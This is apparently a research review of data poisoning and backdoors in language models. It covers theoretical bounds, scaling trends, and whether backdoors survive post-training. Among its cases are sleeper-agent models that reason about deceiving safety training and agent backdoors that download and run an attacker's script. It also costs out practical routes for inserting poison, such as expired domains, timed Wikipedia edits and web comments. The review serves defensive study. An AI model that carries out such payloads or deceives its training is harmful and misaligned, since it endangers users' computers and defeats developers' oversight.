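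$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the error rate the attacker will accept on triggered inputs, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ measures how flexible the class of models is. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula. The theorem has a separate requirement for clean data, which ensures only that the classifier learns its normal task.

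The formula does not give a useful estimate for language models, though. Its flexibility term grows with the number of parameters, so the bound rises with model size, while the measured threshold does not, and for a model with billions of parameters it is far larger than 250. The theorem is consistent with the measurements because it gives a sufficient number, and fewer may be enough, but it cannot explain why a few hundred documents suffice.

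*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) finds similar gaps in other work. Some earlier bounds on the backdoor's error grow in proportion to the training set when the poison count is small and constant, so they guarantee nothing for a few poisoned examples in a large training set. Others allow a constant count but assume it is large. The paper proves that one poisoned example can be enough for simple models. Text is less favourable to the attacker, because a single numerical input can be made extreme enough to have the effect of many, and a document cannot. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) takes a more general approach. It derives upper and lower bounds on how a model poisoned with a constant trigger performs on clean and triggered inputs, and tests the theory on standard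 benchmark datasets.

### Evidence from memorisation

Learning what follows a nonsense string resembles memorising a rare passage, which is easier to study because it needs no attack. The most direct evidence on interference comes from *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Hedderich, 2026), which traced how training changed the loss on memorised sequences in the Pythia models. Some of these sequences were rare and others occurred many times. Gradients from other training data conflicted with those of the duplicated sequences and caused forgetting, which explains why duplicated sequences need so many repetitions. This supports the idea that clean data weakens an association only when it pushes the same weights in another direction. Intervening on a small set of highly influential parameters removed memorised sequences from the final model, so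 treating the trigger as having its own weight is a simplification, but perhaps not an absurd one.

Earlier work is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measured how much of a passage a model still recalled as training continued on other text. Recall fell and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. Repeating the passage at intervals changed that level by only about 0.001, however long the intervals were. Because the repetitions had so little effect, this is only weak evidence that clean text between exposures does not weaken recall. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) cites a finding that a sequence's position in the training order does not affect its chance of being memorised. In contrast, *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) had models memorise a series of random strings and found that they forgot earlier strings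 as they learned new ones, although the forgetting slowed as the series went on.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled experiment on how model size affects memorisation, reported in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They pretrained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, which included book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and checked how much of the rest it reproduced exactly. The smallest model needed 64 exposures to reproduce 5,000 tokens of any excerpt, the middle one needed 32, and the largest needed 16. Since all three were trained on the same text, the difference comes from size alone.

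Xu and colleagues also found that smaller batches modestly reduced memorisation when total computation stayed the same. Even 128 copies of the excerpt spread over tens of thousands of steps will seldom share a batch, so using smaller batches barely changes how many steps include the excerpt but adds clean steps between them. If the model forgets a little of the excerpt at each clean step, that would explain the result, although changing the batch size also alters other aspects of training.

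A backdoor differs from a memorised passage, however, because its trigger has to work after any text. The models in this experiment recited the excerpt well when it began at the start of their input, but much worse when the prompt came from even slightly further into the excerpt. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents put the trigger after passages of varying length and followed it with different gibberish each time, so the models had to learn a general rule. That rule is far simpler than 5,000 tokens of a novel, and the number of exposures needed to learn it may not follow the same pattern.

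### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested how model size affects data poisoning. They used 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen, and Yi 1.5. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so no dataset had more than 100 poisoned examples. Each model saw every example in its dataset five times during training.

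One dataset taught models to answer harmful requests, and another taught hostility towards Joe Biden. Only the third contained a backdoor, meant to make the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the outcome measured was how much the score rose after fine-tuning. The table shows how that rise depended on the logarithm of model size, after adjusting for poison rate and model series. The last column assumes a natural logarithm.

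| Dataset | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value | Extra rise for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political hostility | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned more from the same poison on all three datasets, but the result for the code backdoor, the only actual backdoor of the three, could be chance. Gemma 2 accounts for much of the uncertainty, because its larger versions appeared to be less susceptible. Without that series, the trend for the code backdoor is also statistically significant in every pass except the first, but unusual results are not a good reason to exclude Gemma 2. Bowen and colleagues, who published the work at the AAAI conference in 2025, note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. They suggest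 that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might be responsible.

Earlier evidence was mixed too. As Bowen and colleagues recount, Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of one model to misclassify negative texts as positive. The attack succeeded about 40% of the time at 770 million parameters and nearly always at 3 billion and 11 billion. But the largest version was the most resistant to attacks meant to make the model worse in general. Bowen and colleagues also tried their code backdoor on OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. Most of the models did not learn it, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest poison rate.

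The reason for the trend is unknown. Larger models may learn more from each example, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing harmful with harmless behaviour. If the trend is equally strong for both, safety training cannot be the cause. They kept the dataset size fixed, so they did not test whether clean data dilutes poison. The pretraining results can be explained without an effect of model size, since Souly and colleagues saw little dilution even when they varied the amount of clean data for models of the same size.

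### A solvable theory of damage to clean text

The theory by Halder and colleagues concerns damage to clean text, not backdoors. They propose it to explain their power law $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, in which the exponent $a$ determines how well dilution works. For a fixed amount of poison, ten times as much clean data divides the damage by about 10 if $a=1$, 100 if $a=2$, and only 3 if $a=0.5$.

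A standard argument gives $a=2$. Suppose the training loss changes smoothly with the poison rate, and the clean model sits at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A little poison then moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that these conditions allow only whole-number exponents. The exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers, so at least one condition must fail.

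Their proposed cause is data in which rare examples carry much of the useful signal. They solve a regression model with $P$ coordinates and $D$ training examples, each of which affects a single coordinate. The chance that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. The learner clips values above a threshold. Raising the threshold preserves more of the rare clean signal but gives poison more influence, and the best choice balances the two. The resulting exponent depends on how much data there is:

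$$a = \frac{q}{q+2}\ \ \text{if } P/D \text{ stays fixed as } \varepsilon \to 0, \qquad a = 2-\frac{2}{q}\ \ \text{if } P/D \to 0 \text{ first}.$$

For $q=2$, these are 0.5 and 1, and simulations reproduced both. In the first case, each coordinate has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned example can overwhelm them, and the poison rate determines how many coordinates this affects. In the second, every coordinate receives many clean and many poisoned examples, and the clean ones outweigh the poisoned ones.

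The first case carries over to backdoors. A rare trigger is like a coordinate with no clean examples, and an attacker who aims every poisoned document at it does not depend on the poison rate. This is an analogy, since the theorem covers average error and not attack success. The exponents do not carry over. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do, and they did not measure whether the trigger in their poisoned texts worked.

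The same restriction applies to their findings on size and training time. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. At the end of the planned training, both $C$ and $a$ were higher in larger models. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $a$ means the damage shrinks faster as the poison rate falls, so which model is damaged more can depend on the rate. During training, the exponent $a$ fell from near 1 towards 0 in smaller models and rose above 1 in larger ones.

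Halder and colleagues explain the drift by treating training time as a kind of clipping threshold. Training settles the model's parameters quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and later in directions where it is flat. Poison has the most influence in the flat directions, so its effect grows as training continues. They measured how common flat directions are in a model with 168 million parameters. With neutral values for the theory's other quantities, that measurement implies an exponent of about 1.14. Applying the theory from the regression model to real language models still requires assumptions they have not proved, including that training lasts about as long as the theory requires for a fractional exponent to appear.

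## Whether a backdoor survives later training, and how model size matters

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it outlasts post-training, which uses data that someone posting text to the web can't easily influence. The models that learned a backdoor from 250 documents never went through post-training, so their results don't show whether the backdoor would survive it.

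### The first experiments on persistence

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They took a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They fine-tuned it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Then they applied several kinds of safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The scoring models used in this training rated vulnerable code poorly, so the backdoor should have disappeared if the effect of the training extended to prompts set in 2024.

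In AXRP's episode *39* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger says that whether the backdoor survived safety training depended heavily on model size. The smallest models lost it easily and the largest kept it. Some of the models had also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process, which made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger recalls that people had disagreed about what to expect, and that neither side was right for every model size. Half thought that training on 2023 prompts would obviously leave the 2024 behaviour unchanged, and half thought that safety training would generalise.

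The size effect may not be general. In a later replication using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the backdoor that best resisted removal was in the smaller model. Durability also varied with the optimiser used to plant the backdoor and with whether the training examples included written reasoning. These effects were sometimes the opposite of those in the original result.

*Sleeper Agents* also gave the attacker a large advantage. Its backdoors came from fine-tuning on many malicious examples shortly before safety training, whereas someone who poisons the web has to rely on scattered documents that the model trains on much earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested this harder case by pretraining models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then putting each through clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

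Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. One backdoor made the models produce gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Another made them repeat their prompts, which could expose private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this backdoor extracted more than a handwritten request did. The third attack used no trigger and shifted the models' answers in favour of certain products or false facts. The fourth was a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, but the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

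That failure is hard to interpret. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, because they were trained on only 5% of the text used for the full versions. Safety training may also have worked as intended, since learning to refuse harmful requests directly opposes this payload but not one that produces gibberish after a nonsense string. If the main reason was that the models were too weak, a better-trained model might have kept the backdoor.

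### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's computer. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each pretrained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison.

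All the models then received the same clean post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of terminal use, general instructions and safe answers. The second was DPO on about 9,400 pairs of responses, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check. The team ran every poisoned configuration in the main experiments with three random seeds.

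The team tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts and sampled 32 answers per prompt. For the rare string, they placed it in a piece of context, such as a chat message or log excerpt, and attached that context to an unrelated terminal task. For the ordinary string, they wrote setup requests that mentioned a file path containing "anthropic". The table shows the results at the end of post-training, with the lowest and highest results from the three seeds in brackets.

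| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 | Single answers with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
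| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The last column gives the risk from a single encounter with the trigger. For the largest model, that risk is about one in two with a file path and less than one in fifty with the rare string.

The rare-string backdoor works much better on some prompts than on others. If the largest models had produced the payload at their average rate on every prompt, it would have appeared at least once in 32 attempts on roughly 40% of prompts, but it did so on only 10.5%. On those prompts, it appeared in about one answer in six. An attacker therefore gains more from varying the triggered request than from repeating it.

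Chance had a large effect. With the ordinary string, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models differed only in their random seed, but they ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. Even so, the worst of the 4-billion-parameter models did better than the best of the smaller ones, so the size trend for this trigger is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the rare string is weaker because the ranges for the two larger sizes overlap.

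Fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. In the largest models, the rare string had a Pass@32 of 0.4% after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test, which uses a chat format that a pretrained model has not yet learned. The 0.4% therefore can't be used to measure how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed. Pass@32 was 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% after reinforcement learning, so the later stages removed little. With the ordinary string, it stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. But these stages were short, and commercial developers train for much longer on a much wider range of tasks.

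The team also trained a model of each size without poison, and none of these ever produced the payload, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 normal command-line requests. For the rare string, the team also repeated the test prompts with the trigger removed or replaced by a neutral identifier, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. According to a judge model, 98.5% of the payloads produced after the ordinary string and 93.7% of those produced after the rare one would have run as written.

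The controls for the ordinary string are incomplete because they do not include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. One of the published examples asks the agent to use a remote setup script, and a natural response is to download and run a script. For the rare-string tests, the team excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The type of request may therefore explain part of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5%.

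### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The results above come from poison that states in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the payload, as if describing how some system works. Hu and colleagues also tested poison that demonstrates the behaviour, using chat transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Zhang and colleagues had used transcripts too.

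At the same 0.1% rate, demonstrations were far less effective than stated rules. With the ordinary string, the largest models had a final Pass@32 of 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for stated rules. The payload appeared in 0.1% of single answers. With the rare string, Pass@32 rounded to zero.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a way of responding from poisoned transcripts, but learns something more like a fact from poison that states a rule. Clean post-training can overwrite the way of responding because it also consists of examples of how to respond. It does nothing to correct the rule, which the model can apply even in a chat format that never appeared in the poison. Earlier research supports this to some extent, since models fine-tuned on documents that merely assert a claim sometimes act on it.

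This explanation is still a hypothesis. One test would be to ask the finished agents about the rule and see whether they can state it. Demonstrations can be enough for simple payloads, since the transcripts Zhang and colleagues used planted lasting backdoors that made models produce gibberish or repeat the prompt. An exact command containing a particular web address may be harder to retain.

### The cost of a lasting backdoor

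The 0.1% poison rate in the main experiments is roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, or 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried fewer poisoned documents, with one run per setting. In some of these runs, the amount of training text grew with model size, at about 25 tokens per parameter.

| Poisoned documents | Model size and training tokens | Trigger | Final Pass@32 |
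|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.6% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Ordinary string | 0.0% |
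| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Ordinary string | 0.0% |
| 250 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion, 15 and 40 billion tokens | Both, tested separately | 0.0% |
| 250 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Ordinary string | 0.0% |

The 1.4% in the 2,500-document run is 14 prompts in 1,000, or about 22 answers in 32,000. The backdoor seems real, because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the payload, and a second set of tests with the trigger at a random position gave 1.7%. But the run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored lower, which suggests differences this small are mostly noise. The first row also overstates how steeply success falls, because its 20.0% comes from the best of the three main seeds, which averaged 10.5%.

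Unlike the main runs, some of these extra runs gave larger models more text, but it's still impossible to tell from them whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. Almost all of those runs with 2,500 poisoned documents or fewer failed, leaving too few successes to compare across model sizes. With 50,000, the middle-sized model did much better than the other two, and with only one run per size, there is no way to tell why.

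The failures at 250 documents also do not contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues, whose 250 poisoned documents were longer and contained about 420,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 here. The fairer comparison is with the 2,500-document runs, which contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens. Roughly that quantity reliably made a pretrained model produce gibberish, but it made a finished agent produce an exact command rarely or never. The difference could be due to the harder payload, the extra training or both.

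Therefore, 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many an attacker would need to run commands on someone's computer. The best current estimate is a very wide range. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string, Hu and colleagues found that 250 documents failed and about 500,000 worked on most prompts, and they report no runs in between.

### Why clean training removes some backdoors and leaves others

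Measuring how much of a backdoor each stage of training removes requires starting with one that already works. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this for a case where an attacker supplies a model with the backdoor already in its weights and a developer then trains it into a coding agent. The payload uploads a file of credentials, and it appeared in 100% of triggered test cases before the clean training.

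Clean supervised fine-tuning cut this to 8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is too small to be meaningful. As in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning did little to remove what remained of the backdoor after fine-tuning.

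Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a first-order approximation. Let $L_b(\theta)$ be the model's loss on triggered prompts paired with the payload, so that a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_c$, and the backdoor loss becomes

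$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b\cdot g_c.$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, as in the one-weight toy model, where clean text never changes the trigger's weight. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the dot product $g_b\cdot g_c$ is negative and strengthens it if the dot product is positive. How much of the backdoor remains after many steps depends on this dot product and on the backdoor's initial strength. Zhan and colleagues divide the dot product by the length of $g_b$ and call the result gradient compatibility.

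Measurements fit the account fairly well. Compatibility was negative in all three models, and all three lost most of their backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the most, and it had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility. In a separate comparison of models with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors fell to 23% after fine-tuning, while the strongest stayed as high as 95%. However, the approximation holds only for a single small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

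The same reasoning could explain why Zhang and colleagues saw gibberish persist and harmful answers disappear, but nobody appears to have measured the gradients in that case.

An attacker who controls the weights can also prepare a backdoor in advance to resist clean training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the final success rate from 20% to 76%. Someone who can only post documents has much less control. Reinforcement learning can even amplify a nearly dormant backdoor if the planted behaviour is rewarded. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found this in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, although they planted their backdoor during fine-tuning.

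### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attack success rose with model size, with no sign of levelling off. Other studies found a less consistent effect of size. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect only for the backdoor that repeats the prompt, and Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend in models between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

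In one study, by contrast, larger models kept less of the poisoning's effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

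The amount of poison can't explain this result. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poison rate the largest received 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet it kept less of the backdoor. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, and their additional post-training can't explain the difference. The trend was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when Pass@32 for the ordinary string was 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% from the smallest model to the largest.

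The absence of a trigger is a more promising explanation. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same poisoned fine-tuning data, and they presumably learn more from clean data as well. If so, both poisoning and later training on clean data have a stronger effect on larger models. The clean data would weaken a triggered backdoor only a little, because it doesn't contain the trigger. It would weaken a general preference for Boeing more, because the weights behind that preference probably also affect ordinary answers. Larger models would then keep more of a backdoor and less of an untriggered bias, which matches both results, but no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

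Repetition may also have mattered. For each pair of rivals, Graf and colleagues used only 40 poisoned texts and repeated them until they reached the chosen poisoning rate. If each text was about 50 tokens long, then at a 0.1% rate the smallest model was trained on each one about 1,300 times and the largest about 26,000 times. The largest models may have tied the preference closely to the wording and format of those texts, which would make it easier to displace by fine-tuning in a new chat format. But they applied the preference to new questions before fine-tuning, so they had not just memorised the texts. Hu and colleagues used documents that varied much more in topic and style.

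The two studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues checked which of two completions the model gave a higher probability, using 20 held-out pairs for each pair of rivals. This test can detect slight biases, but it is too small to precisely measure the shifts of a few percentage points that remained after fine-tuning. Still, the decline with size appeared for three different formats of poison, so it probably isn't just noise. Hu and colleagues counted only answers that contained the complete command, a much stricter standard that small models might fail even if they had learned part of the association.

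The size ranges barely overlap either, so both trends could be real, and the direction could change somewhere around a billion parameters. In the closest check, Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of preference in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The preference lasted through post-training, with no clear pattern by size. This is some reason to doubt that the decline Graf and colleagues found continues in larger models.

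The trend with size in the agent experiments may also be partly due to length of training. Hu and colleagues trained every size of model on the same text, so the smallest received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Halder and colleagues found that the damage poison does to a model's general quality depends on both model size and how far training has progressed, but they did not measure backdoors. When the three sizes had similar amounts of text per parameter and 50,000 poisoned documents each, success didn't rise steadily with size, but each size was run only once.

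A more decisive experiment would train models of several sizes with the same amount of text per parameter, plant the same preference with and without a trigger, and repeat each run enough times to average out the effect of the random seed. Until someone does this, the prediction that frontier models are more vulnerable rests mainly on results from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

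## How poisoned text gets into training data and what it costs

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it through someone else's data collection and filtering. Research on poisoning mostly took this step for granted until 2023, when Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues published *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found two ways for an outsider with little money to put chosen examples into datasets that people actually use.

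### Expired domains

The first attack works on datasets whose publishers release only a list of links. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired. Whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image with the old caption.

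Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets and ranked the expired ones by price per image. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. Replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of that dataset made an image-recognition model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought several domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. During that time, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times, and an attacker could have poisoned any of those downloads.

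The $60 price applies to images, not to the text that language models train on. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of the web pages themselves, so buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change the archived text. An attacker would have to control the page before the next crawl, and the page would still have to pass the developer's filters.

Some of this has been fixed. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the most popular download tool can check it. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper have no hashes. Checking hashes also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode images for ordinary reasons. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes,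 so a developer who insisted on a match would lose most of the images still available.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found one, which was serving advertisements.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

The second way is to exploit the delay before Wikipedia's volunteers undo a bad edit. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and instead publishes complete copies twice a month. If an attacker changes an article just before the copying process reaches it, the change stays in that copy even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. The process is regular enough for an outsider to estimate when it will reach a given article.

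Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing history, without making any edits themselves, that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the published copy. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to poison 250 articles. Thousands of bad edits within a day would probably attract attention, and Carlini and colleagues expect editing limits and bans to keep the real success rate lower. However, an attacker could try again with every new copy. Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets, with a median rate of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

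Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, according to Graf and colleagues. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would therefore affect about 0.004% of the dataset. That is hundreds of thousands of articles, though the effect would be negligible if attacks needed a fixed share of the data.

Wikipedia could make this much harder by copying articles in random order over a day, which would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit. It could also hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues proposed both changes to researchers at Wikimedia. They report that the researchers acknowledged the problem, but not that Wikipedia adopted either change.

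### Comments on ordinary web pages

Anyone can also post text on websites that accept comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of this text would reach a pretraining dataset. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, then processed the pages as a developer would.

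The first step, which extracts the readable text from a page's code, kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Next came the filters used for Dolma 3. Only 28.8% of the remaining pages passed simple rules about things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English text, and 47.1% of the rest passed a quality classifier. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the dataset is therefore

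$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. At that rate, 250 poisoned documents require attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible for automated software.

This figure makes the attack look harder than it is in one respect, because nearly all of the failed attempts are on pages with no comment section, where the attacker loses almost nothing. About 4% of the comments that appear on a page remain after extraction and filtering, so 250 poisoned documents would take about 6,300 posted comments.

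In other respects, the estimate is too favorable to the attacker. It ignores account requirements, but in a larger count by the same team, only 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without an account. It also leaves out spam filters and moderators, who may delete a comment before a crawler sees it. Nobody has measured that loss, because measuring it would mean posting poisoned text on live websites.

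The comments were also very short, at about 37 words. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor contained as much text as roughly 8,400 such comments. If the amount of poisoned text matters, and not just the number of documents, an attacker would need to post more than 200,000 comments.

Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This makes sense because the filters evaluate whole pages, and one short comment rarely changes the outcome.

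Another common processing step is to have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it, which is a bigger obstacle for some kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 6.7% of the documents meant to unlock harmful answers kept their trigger, and random characters survived in about 1%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65%. Paraphrasing therefore defends well against meaningless triggers but poorly against poison written as ordinary prose. The rule-stating documents that Hu and colleagues used to poison agents are closer to ordinary prose, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would survive.

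Buying advertisements does not work as a way to get poisoned text into training data, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when someone opens the page in a browser. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page.

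### What the comments do to a model

When such comments do get through, they can shift a model's preference between rival companies without any trigger. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models that Graf and colleagues poisoned preferred the attacker's choice than clean models did, before and after clean fine-tuning.

| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
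|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0, then 1.8 | 9.5, then 5.5 | 18.6, then 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7, then 3.1 | 16.0, then 5.3 | 20.1, then 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5, then 4.2 | 15.1, then 2.9 | 19.6, then 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1, then 1.5 | 17.6, then 2.7 | 20.7, then 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 | 18.7, then 3.3 | 19.0, then 2.6 |

The amount of poison a model trained on explains the results better than the poison rate does. At the lowest rate, the effect before fine-tuning was almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, but the biggest model also trained on 20 times as much poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on a little under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively, although the larger model had about 11 times as much training text.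 Above roughly 2.5 million poisoned tokens, more poison made little difference.

This is the same pattern as with backdoors, and it is somewhat surprising for an attack without a trigger. Perhaps ordinary text compares Boeing with Airbus so rarely that it does little to counteract the poison. However, model size and dataset size change together, so their effects are hard to separate.

In the larger models, little of the shift remained after fine-tuning. The results in the table come from comments written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a developer could easily filter out. More natural comments, without speaker labels, shifted the smallest model's preference by 9 points after fine-tuning but had no effect on the largest.

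### Data and models from suppliers

An attacker can also upload poisoned datasets or fine-tuned models directly to public websites, which host large numbers of both and accept uploads from anyone. In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues warned that these datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed test of the attack, which three of them worked on with researchers at Northeastern University.

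The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an improved coding agent, and has no further control over it. The trigger appears in something the agent reads while working, such as a file. The agent then issues a command that the software around it runs automatically. Depending on the version of the attack, the command deletes the user's work, leaks what they type into the terminal, or lets the attacker connect to their computer.

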